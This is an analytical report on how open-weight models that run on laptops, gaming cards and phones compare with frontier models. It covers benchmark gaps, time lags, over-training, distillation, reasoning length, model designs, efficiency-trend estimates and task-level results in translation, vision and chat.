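Qwen3.8 27B's relative score also fell as the tests changed. It had been level with GPT-5.6 Luna, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives it 34 points to Luna's 37 on version 4.3.2. Artificial Analysis later listed Claude Opus 5 at 44, probably on version 5, where Qwen3.8 27B scores 20. If so, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8 27B grew from 11 points to 24, although neither model changed. Version 5 has more long agentic tasks, where Claude Opus 5 seems to keep more of its advantage.

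### Two years on the same laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Its author picked a model roughly every six months and used scores from version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index throughout. The table adds ECI scores from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, with the frontier as of the end of each month.

| Date | Laptop model | Intelligence Index 4.0 | ECI | Frontier model | ECI | ECI gap |
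|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 | 122.7 | GPT-4o | 128.9 | 6 points |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 16 | 129.4 | o1-mini | 136.7 | 7 points |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 127.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.1 | 18 points |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 | 140.8 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.2 | 9 points |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | – | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |

The March 2025 entry is too low. Qwen2.5 72B still ran on the same laptop and scored 2 points more than Llama 3.3 70B. QwQ-32B, which came out that month and needs far less memory, was probably better than both.

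The post describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is correct:

47 ÷ 10 = 4.7, which is 2.23 doublings

24 months ÷ 2.23 = 10.7 months

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the index has no natural zero. A model that scores zero has failed every task in these tests, but it might still do easier ones. If the index also included 20 points for tasks that every model can do, the same models' scores would rise from 30 to 67, and the doubling time would be almost 21 months.

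The ratio also depends on the scale. From Llama 3 70B to gpt-oss-120B, the Intelligence Index score more than tripled while the ECI score rose by 15%. Small starting scores produce absurd ratios. In Epoch AI's August 2025 data, Mistral 7B scored 1 and, less than nine months later, Gemma 2 27B scored 20, which would be a doubling every two months.

The doubling also can't continue for long, because at that rate the score would reach 102 by May 2027, and the index has a maximum of 100. The post forecasts about 75, which does not match its own doubling time.

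The post's comparison with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is not meaningful either, because the scale has no natural zero.

The series shows a gain of 37 points on a fixed set of tests, on a laptop whose maximum memory never changed. Frontier models were improving too, so this gain alone does not show that the gap narrowed. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Flash by 13 points on version 4.0. Its lead over the laptop was probably slightly larger, because the laptop runs a heavily compressed copy of V4 Flash.

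### Open-weight models of any size

The best open-weight models, most of which need a server, have stayed closer to the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by three months on average since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 ECI points. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, which it calls slightly larger. Using a stricter matching rule raises the 2026 lag from four months to six, a bigger difference than the one-month increase between the two estimates.

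Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that each new gap between open and closed models closes faster than the last. They divide the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and ask how long open-weight models of any size took to match the first leading closed model of each era.

- The early scaling era began with a gap of 35.8 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 70B, on a scale where the era's best model scores 100 on each test. Llama 3.1 405B closed it in July 2024.
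- The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and its May 2025 update closed the gap after 8.5 months.
- The agentic era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But three eras give only two halvings, and the result depends on which model they count from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Counted from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The method also measures how long open-weight models take to match the first model of an era, while the frontier keeps improving.

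Cloutier and colleagues are cautious about benchmarks too. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work.

Open-weight models also gained on the frontier in the Intelligence Index during the summer of 2026. In April, GLM-5.1 was 6 points behind the frontier on version 4.0. In July, Kimi K3 was 4 points behind Claude Opus 5 (57 to 61), according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). In August, the gap was 3 points, with GLM-5.3 at 60, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and Claude Opus 5 at 63. By late November, the gap was 19 points on version 5. New frontier models and harder tests both contributed to the increase, but the published scores do not separate their effects.

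### Narrowing, steady or widening?

The answer depends on the measure and on the group of models.

| Measure | Models | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena score gap | gaming card | 130 points, September 2023 | 79 points, August 2025 | narrower |
| Catch-up time by era | any size | 8.5 months, from September 2024 | 4.8 to 6 months, from late 2025 | narrower |
| Intelligence Index lag at release | gaming card | 6 months, July 2025 | 5 to 6 months, August 2026 | steady |
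| Average ECI lag | any size | 3 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, early 2026 | steady or slightly longer |
| ECI lag at release | gaming card | 6 months, March 2025 | 11 months, February 2026 | longer |
| ECI score gap | gaming card | 12 points, February 2026 | 20 to 26 points, December 2026 | wider |

The evidence that the gap has narrowed is weak for models that run on gaming cards. It comes mainly from LMArena, where much of the improvement happened before June 2024 and started from a very low level. LMArena voters may also miss differences between models on easy questions. The evidence that open-weight models have caught up faster in later eras is about models that mostly don't fit on consumer hardware.

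A steady time lag fits the evidence better. Nearly all the later estimates, up to August 2026, fall within the range of Epoch AI's averages for 2023 to 2025, which is 6 to 12 months. The lag appears longer in the ECI figures, but they come from a few models with wide intervals. Qwen3.5 35B A3B was also not the best local model of its generation. It scored 37 on version 4.0, 5 points below Qwen3.5 27B, whose lag was probably shorter than 11 months.

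The lag has grown by about a month every month since August 2026, because no new model that runs on a gaming graphics card has clearly beaten Qwen3.8 27B. That brings the estimate to 12 to 16 months in December. The lag also grew in late 2024, until QwQ-32B and Gemma 3 27B were released, and one strong release could shrink it again.

The evidence that the score gap has widened is stronger. The frontier gained only 4 ECI points in the 15 months after GPT-4, but recently it has gained about 14 a year, so the same lag in time now corresponds to a gap several times as large in points. The December figure of 20 to 26 points is a conversion from other indices and could be off by several points, but even its lower end is well above February's 12 points.

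## Why do small models improve so quickly?

The frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, so local models have to gain about as much to stay about a year behind it. The memory of consumer hardware has changed little since 2023, so developers have had to improve these models without making them larger. They have trained small models on far more text, used larger models to teach them, and had them write out long reasoning before they answer. Newer designs also perform better with the same memory or computation. The model size needed for a given score seems to have halved every three to four months, although tuning for benchmarks probably accounts for part of that.

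### Training on more text

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token during pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a simple formula predicts the loss:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and estimated the constants again:

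loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

Training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained at that ratio is called compute-optimal, or Chinchilla-optimal, after DeepMind's 70B model Chinchilla. The ratio doesn't account for the resources needed to run the model afterwards. Someone with a 16 GB laptop needs a small model, and a developer can make up for the smaller size by training it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

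The formula gives these results for four models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Loss | Operations (10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.16 trillion | 20 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 2.157 | 0.08 |
| 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 | 7.2 |
| 33B | 0.66 trillion | 20 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 2.022 | 1.3 |
| 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 5.9 |

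The model in the second row is close to Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the formula, it matches a compute-optimal 33B model. Compared with that larger model, the developer uses about 5.5 times as much computation for training, but everyone who runs the smaller model needs only a quarter of the memory.

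Extra data can make up for a model's smaller size only up to a point. Even with infinite data, the 8B model's loss would stay above 1.990, so it could never match the 70B model in the last row.

The 33B equivalent is probably too generous, because the constants come from training runs with at most 500 billion tokens. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any data. The loss kept falling up to the highest ratio, although only the 150M model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. The loss fell more slowly than the formula predicts when its constants are fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios.

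Developers also have a financial reason to over-train, because a smaller model costs less to serve. In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13B model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Training a 7B model on more data instead reduces the total computation for training and use by 17%.

The case for over-training becomes stronger if the model can try each problem several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho et al., 2026) compared very small models given equal compute for training and equal compute for answering. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a compute-optimal 455M model could make about two attempts per question, and a 37M model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter could make 27. The smaller model gave at least one correct answer on 49.9% of questions,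 and the larger on 27.3%. This advantage is only useful where someone can tell which answer is right, for example by running a program's tests. The over-trained models still did better after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the best ratio of training data to model size fell somewhat.

In practice, the ratio has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight models of any size grew by a factor of 3.1 each year from 2022 to mid-2025, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio by the end of that period. Some of that growth reflects the move to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2, for example, had 484 training tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per total parameter, which is below the Chinchilla ratio, according to the underlying data in Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*.

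Dense models of a size that fits on a gaming card at 4 bits show the effect of data alone:

| Release | Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Falcon-40B | 1 trillion | 25 |
| November 2023 | Yi-34B | 3.1 trillion | 91 |
| December 2024 | EXAONE 3.5 32B | 6.5 trillion | 203 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B | 18 trillion | 554 |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 14 trillion | 438 |

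Models for phones are trained on even more data relative to their size. According to *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of training very small models, the 135M version of SmolLM2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or almost 15,000 per parameter.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), which are better to learn from than ordinary text. The student can learn from the teacher's full output probabilities or only from its written answers.

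With full probabilities, training reduces the following quantity at every position in the text:

distillation loss = sum over all tokens of p(teacher) × ln(p(teacher) ÷ p(student))

It is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and "blue" almost nothing. Ordinary text shows the student only that the next word was "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "blue" is not, so the student learns more from each token.

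In its report on Gemma 2 (2024), Google isolated the effect of distillation by training two versions of a 2B model on 500 billion tokens each, one on the text alone and one to match the next-token probabilities of a 7B teacher model. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its simple form, requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. Companies that host frontier models normally return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. An outside developer therefore has to train the student on the teacher's written answers. The teacher solves a large set of problems, the developer discards the poor solutions, and the student learns to predict the rest token by token, as in ordinary training.

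In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared this approach with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. It trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B. One learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped generate. The other went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher model.

| Test | Taught with R1's answers | Reinforcement learning alone |
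|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The student did better on all three tests and took far less computation to train, if the cost of building R1 is left out.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) describes a method that combines the strengths of learning from a teacher's answers and reinforcement learning. An 8B student trained on written answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. When the same student instead wrote its own answers and adjusted its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, its score rose to 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning here marks a whole answer as correct or incorrect, while the teacher's probabilities give feedback on each token. The student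 also practises on the mistakes it makes itself.

A developer can also make the student by cutting down a larger model. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines releases Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model for laptops* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines removed two-thirds of the model's experts during training, then trained the rest on a trillion tokens from a larger Inkling model. The student starts with much of what the original learned, and the further training repairs the damage from the cuts.

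Teacher models often come from other companies. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final training of its first Inkling model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

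### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In the form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

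advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one has −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A small model therefore improves mainly on problems it can already solve occasionally. Distillation can train it on solutions it would never have found, which helps explain DeepSeek's result. *L20-Edu-135M* notes that most reported successes with this kind of reinforcement learning involve much larger models or strong starting data.

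This training also tends to make answers longer. A model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so a problem with many dependent steps may need more than one pass. Writing the steps down lets the model use earlier results in later passes. A small model can therefore become more accurate by taking longer to answer.

Artificial Analysis counts the output tokens a model uses to complete the Intelligence Index. The table shows version 4.0 scores from March and April 2026. The figures for the 2B, 4B and 9B models come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). Computation is parameters multiplied by output tokens, scaled so that the 27B model without reasoning equals 1.

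| Model | Reasoning | Score | Output tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | on | 42 | 98 million | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | off | 37 | 25 million | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 39 | 39 million | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 32 | 7.1 million | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | on | 32 | 260 million | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | on | 27 | 240 million | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | on | 16 | 390 million | 1.2 |

With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B scored 5 points higher and used about four times as many tokens, while Gemma 4 31B scored 7 points higher and used 5.5 times as many.

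The smaller Qwen models generated the most text, but the 9B model with reasoning still scored 5 points lower than the 27B model without it and needed 3.5 times the computation. Running a smaller model with long reasoning saves memory, so it makes sense on a phone or a 16 GB laptop, which can't hold the 27B model. On a machine that can hold both, the 27B model with reasoning switched off gives better answers sooner.

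The table also helps separate the effect of reasoning from the other causes. Gemma 4 31B scored 29 points more than Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning mode, and still scored 22 points more with reasoning switched off. Longer answers therefore directly account for only about a quarter of the gain between generations. Reasoning's indirect share may be larger, since training for it can improve a model's short answers too. Reasoning also matters more on version 5, where Qwen3.8 27B loses half its score without it.

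### Designs that save memory or computation

Mixture of experts reduces computation but requires more memory. Two Qwen3.5 models both scored 42 on version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis. One is a dense model with 27 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion, 10 billion of them active. The mixture-of-experts model does a little over a third as much calculation for each token as the dense model but takes 4.5 times the memory.

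Qwen3.5 35B A3B wrote about as many tokens as the dense 27B model and scored 5 points lower, but it needed only a ninth of the calculation per token. That is a poor trade on a gaming card, which has fast memory but little of it, and a good one on a laptop with slow memory. By April 2026, five developers had released six models with 3 to 4 billion active parameters, a class that Artificial Analysis says did not exist a year earlier. These models are also cheaper to train, because the number of operations depends on the active parameters, which leaves developers more of their budget for extra data.

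A looped transformer makes the opposite exchange, using more computation to save memory. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six. Each token goes through the first and last blocks once and through the two middle blocks three times:

6 + (3 × 12) + 6 = 48 layers of calculation, from the weights of 24

Inkling 2 Mini has 3.4 billion active parameters, but it uses some of them more than once, for a total of 5.4 billion per token. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives its memory footprint as about 20 GB. That is well above the 14 GB it would need if every layer used 4 bits, partly because the last four layers use 8. The model is therefore a tighter fit on a 24 GB card than its parameter count suggests.

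To isolate the effect of looping, Thinking Machines trained a research model that can run with different numbers of loops. With one loop and no written reasoning, the model could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds. With three loops, it could handle tasks that take 37 seconds. Scores on a test of step-by-step reasoning kept rising up to ten loops, twice as many as in training, and the written reasoning became shorter. The extra loops improved results on long documents but not on tests of factual knowledge, which depends mostly on the total number of parameters.

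The company also compared Inkling 2 Mini with a version that had no loops. The Next Web reported that this version cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computation in use to match the looped one. The savings in use therefore seem to outweigh the extra training cost quickly, at least in the developer's own tests. But looping is worse for safety, because people can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

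An outside comparison also favours Inkling 2 Mini, although it doesn't separate the effect of looping from the other causes. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that the model matched Qwen3.8 27B on version 5 of the Intelligence Index with a fifth of the active parameters. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more tokens but, by the firm's estimate, needed 2.8 times less computation. Much of the saving must come from Inkling's mixture-of-experts design, since Qwen3.8 27B is dense.

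### How fast, and measured by what?

Estimates of the overall rate of improvement range from 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. They all measure how quickly the resources needed to reach a fixed level of ability shrink, but they differ in which resources they count.

The "densing law" counts parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues proposed it in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's density as

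density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. The effective count is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its benchmark performance, so a 3B model that does as well as a 6B reference model has a density of 2. Among open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or every 3.5 months in the 2025 version of the paper. At the slower rate, the model size needed for a given level of performance falls about 11-fold per year.

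Recent local models fit this rate fairly well. K2 Horizon 7B, which was available by 20 November 2026, scores 256 on the Progress Index, about the same as Gemma 4 31B from April, with 253. The size fell 4.4-fold in at most seven and a half months:

31 ÷ 7 = 4.4, which is 2.1 halvings

7.5 months ÷ 2.1 ≈ 3.5 months per halving

This is only one pair of models, though, and Gemma 4 31B was not the strongest of its size in April. Comparing with the strongest would give a slower rate.

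*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates how the price of running a whole benchmark changed between April 2024 and late 2025 among models with the same score. Unlike the price of a single token, this measure includes the cost of longer reasoning. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for models that offered the best score for their price.

Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so they sell for close to what they cost to run. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices then left about a 3-fold improvement per year from better models and software. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

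The most disputed estimates count training computation. Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to pre-train a model of a given ability had fallen about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. A later calculation, for models from 2023 to 2025, covers "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly other developers can reproduce an ability more cheaply once someone has reached it. It works in three steps:

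1. Choose a score on the Intelligence Index and find the first model that reached it.
2. Find each later model that reached the same score with less training computation than any before it, and fit a line through them.
3. Repeat this for other scores and combine the rates.

The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. Critics objected that the rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which they said suggests the method is unreliable. They also argued that the trend started from unusually inefficient models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Removing those two models lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged, so they explain little of the result.

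Two other objections are harder to answer. Later models may be better tuned for the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use, where this method doesn't count it. But the disagreement about the size of the effect is fairly small. For the following year, the leading critic predicted a roughly 13-fold fall in the training compute needed to reach one particular score, which the calculation's author also thought likely. The critic expected true progress to be less than that, but still more than 3-fold.

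| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Cost it counts | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densing law | performance on a set of benchmarks | parameters | about 11-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | score on one benchmark | price of running the test | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, adjusted | score on one benchmark | price, without competition and cheaper chips | about 3-fold |
| Pre-training progress, 2012 to 2023 | ability after pre-training | training computation | about 3-fold |
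| Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | Intelligence Index score | training computation | 16- to 57-fold |

These rates can all be roughly right, because each cause of improvement affects parameter count, training computation and the price of an answer differently. Over-training reduces the number of parameters needed but uses more training computation, as with the 8B model that matches a 33B one. Longer reasoning also reduces the number of parameters needed, but it raises the price of an answer. Mixture of experts lowers the price and the training computation but leaves the model too large for many devices. Distillation lowers all three measures, because none of the estimates includes the teacher's training. That is probably one reason catch-up progress looks so much faster than the older estimate for pre-training.

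For someone with a fixed amount of memory, the densing law is the most relevant of these measures. It also suggests why fast improvement has not closed the gap. Frontier developers use the same methods on much larger models, so a local model has to wait until the size needed for a given ability has shrunk enough:

time lag ≈ 3.5 months × log₂(frontier model's size ÷ local model's size)

If a frontier model had 600 billion parameters, a 30B model would be 4.3 halvings smaller, which corresponds to a lag of about 15 months. Nobody can test this properly while the sizes of frontier models remain unpublished. But if the halving rate and the size ratio stay about the same, the lag will too, however quickly small models improve.

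## Which tasks do models on consumer hardware handle well?

Models with about 30 billion parameters, which fit on a gaming graphics card or a 32 GB laptop, come close to frontier models at everyday translation, ordinary chat questions and finding objects in a picture. Phone-sized models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, do worse at all of these, and much worse with rare languages and specialist texts. With extra training on one narrow task, however, a small model can outperform frontier models at that task. A model with half a billion parameters has done so at classifying how two names in a sentence are related.

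### A million queries

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, gave about a million queries to more than 20 local models and to three frontier models of the time: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each query was a single message with no follow-up. The queries came from four sources:

| Source | Queries | Content | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
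| WildChat | 500,000 | messages people sent to ChatGPT | an AI judge rates the answer at least as good as Qwen3 235B's |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | questions in maths, physics and other subjects | an AI judge finds that it agrees with a reference answer |
| SuperGPQA | 26,500 | graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines | the right option |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | general knowledge questions with ten options | the right option |

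Before sampling, the researchers removed duplicates, unintelligible messages, non-English chats and anything longer than 32,000 characters. A small OpenAI model then sorted the queries into 22 occupational fields.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, regardless of its total parameter count. This includes gpt-oss-120B, which needs a machine with 128 GB of memory. Their hardware included an Apple desktop with the M4 Max chip, workstation cards with 24 and 48 GB of memory, several data-centre chips and an iPhone 16 Pro.

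Their headline result is that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries. A query counts towards this figure if at least one of the local models answered it acceptably, so matching it in practice would mean knowing in advance which model to ask. The size of the pool also inflates the figure. On questions with ten options, 20 models guessing independently at random would include a right answer 88% of the time:

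1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Single models did less well. The last column gives all four sources equal weight.

| Model | Hardware | Chat | Reasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24 GB card | 77% | 67% | 73% | 49% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 GB card | 76% | 70% | 78% | 57% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 128 GB laptop | 89% | 65% | 78% | 55% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | cloud | 82% | 83% | 87% | 64% | 79% |
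| Gemini 2.5 Pro | cloud | 90% | 78% | 87% | 67% | 80% |

The chat column is the least reliable. It ranks gpt-oss-120B above GPT-5, which suggests that the judge's scores reflected style as well as substance. The models' answers were also compared with those of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, rather than a frontier model. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3 235B in another. If Qwen3 235B was the judge, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

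Models small enough for a phone fell further behind. Qwen3 4B averaged about 50% on server hardware. In a smaller test at 4 bits, it answered 38% of queries acceptably on the iPhone and took 37 seconds per query. At the same precision on the M4 Max, it answered 44.5% acceptably and took 3.5 seconds per query.

The share of questions that the best single local model could answer tripled in two years, from 23.2% in 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B) to 48.7% in 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71.3% in 2025 (gpt-oss-120B). The move from a 24 GB card to a 128 GB desktop explains little of the rise, because gpt-oss-20B fits on the 24 GB card and averages 67%. The rise measures progress against a fixed standard rather than the gap with frontier models, because the reference answers were the same for every year's models.

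The title refers to accuracy divided by the power the chip draws. This ratio rose 5.3-fold over the two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

### Differences between fields

The table shows the share of queries that at least one local model answered acceptably. This share varied greatly by field for reasoning questions but hardly at all for chat.

| Field | Chat | Reasoning questions |
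|---|---|---|
| Education | 97% | 80% |
| Law | 99% | 69% |
| Computing and mathematics | 99% | 67% |
| Life, physical and social science | 99% | 61% |
| Business and finance | 98% | 55% |
| Architecture and engineering | 99% | 41% |

The paper gives two conflicting figures for all reasoning questions combined, 63% and 88%, so its ranking of the fields is more reliable than its percentages.

Progress was also slowest on hard reasoning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted queries into five levels by the size of model needed to solve them. On the second-hardest level, the success rate rose from 8% in 2023 to 32% in 2025 for reasoning queries, and from 18% to 93% for chat queries.

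The sample leaves out much of what people now do with AI, especially long agentic work. It also has no multi-turn conversations, images or very long documents. Almost half of the chat messages concern arts, entertainment and media, and the NaturalReasoning half of the sample did not come from chatbot users. The researchers also tested 245 agentic tasks, but only with open-weight models, so that test does not measure the gap to frontier models. The 88.7% figure therefore describes performance on short, self-contained questions in 2025.

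### Translation

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports tests from November 2026 that compare current local and frontier models on the same texts. Two AI judges scored the translations from 0 to 100. Hy-MT3 is Tencent's own family of open-weight translation models.

| Model | Everyday texts | Knowledge-heavy texts | English and common languages | English and 64 rarer languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
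| Gemma 4 E4B (phone) | 82.0 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| Hy-MT3 1.8B (phone) | 84.5 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 90.6 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.9 | 87.3 | 94.9 | 90.5 |
| Hy-MT3 30B A3B | 91.3 | 88.9 | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

On everyday texts, the local models with about 30 billion parameters are within 4 points of GPT-6.1 Sol, and the phone-sized ones are 8 to 11 points behind. On knowledge-heavy texts, the larger local models are 4 to 6 points behind and the phone-sized ones 17 or 18. The Hunyuan Team attributes the wider gap to larger models having more room to store knowledge of the world and of specialist subjects.

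Even the larger local models can translate some languages poorly. In translation between Mandarin and five other languages, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 64. Tencent's 30B model, which was trained specifically for translation, scored 84.

A model can score highly and still make errors. The judges found at least one mistranslation in 32% of the 30B model's everyday texts. The scoring method is also imperfect. It agreed with experts on which of two translations was better 60% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for professional annotators. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, particularly when a developer tests its own models.

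### Images and video

*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pictures and video from warehouses, roads and public spaces, mostly from fixed cameras. Quantized to 4 bits, Qwen3.5 9B needs about 6 GB of memory and runs on an ordinary 16 GB laptop.

| Task | Gemma 4 E2B (phone) | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding all objects of a given type | 45 | 77 | 85 | 69 | 82 |
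| Finding an object from a description | 6 | 77 | 76 | 69 | 76 |
| Answering questions about a video | 46 | 72 | 68 | 78 | 77 |
| Checking whether an event happened | 28 | 47 | 55 | 76 | 82 |
| Following one object through a video | 12 | 24 | 24 | 75 | 76 |

Qwen3.5 27B matches or beats both hosted models at finding things in a single picture. The 9B model does too, except that it trails Gemini 3.6 Flash by 5 points at finding all objects of a given type. But both Qwen models score less than a third as high as the hosted models at tracking an object through a video. Bhat and colleagues found that open-weight models' tracking scores depended more on what the models were trained for than on their size. Among three models built on the same base, the one with the most training data about the physical world scored 26 points higher than the one with the least. The tracking videos were computer-generated,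 so results on real footage might differ.

Some phone-sized models do better than Gemma 4 E2B at reasoning about images. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 4B scored 65% on MMMU-Pro, which tests this skill, and Qwen3.5 9B scored 69%. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 26%.

### Mathematics, short programs and single tool calls

Small models also do well on competition mathematics and short programs. The 4-bit Qwen3 30B model that Lian and colleagues tested scored within 13 points of the maximum in maths and 10 in programming, so a frontier model could not lead it by more than that. The 4B model was about 14 points behind the 30B model in maths but matched it in programming. Most models now solve nearly all school arithmetic problems, which are easier.

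These gaps are narrow partly because the tests are too easy for the best models. GPT-5 led gpt-oss-20B by 16 points on NaturalReasoning, which has more open-ended questions.

A single tool call resembles extraction, because the model picks a function from a list in the prompt and fills in its fields from the user's request. Reliability differs between models, as Jang and colleagues' customer service tests showed for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B.

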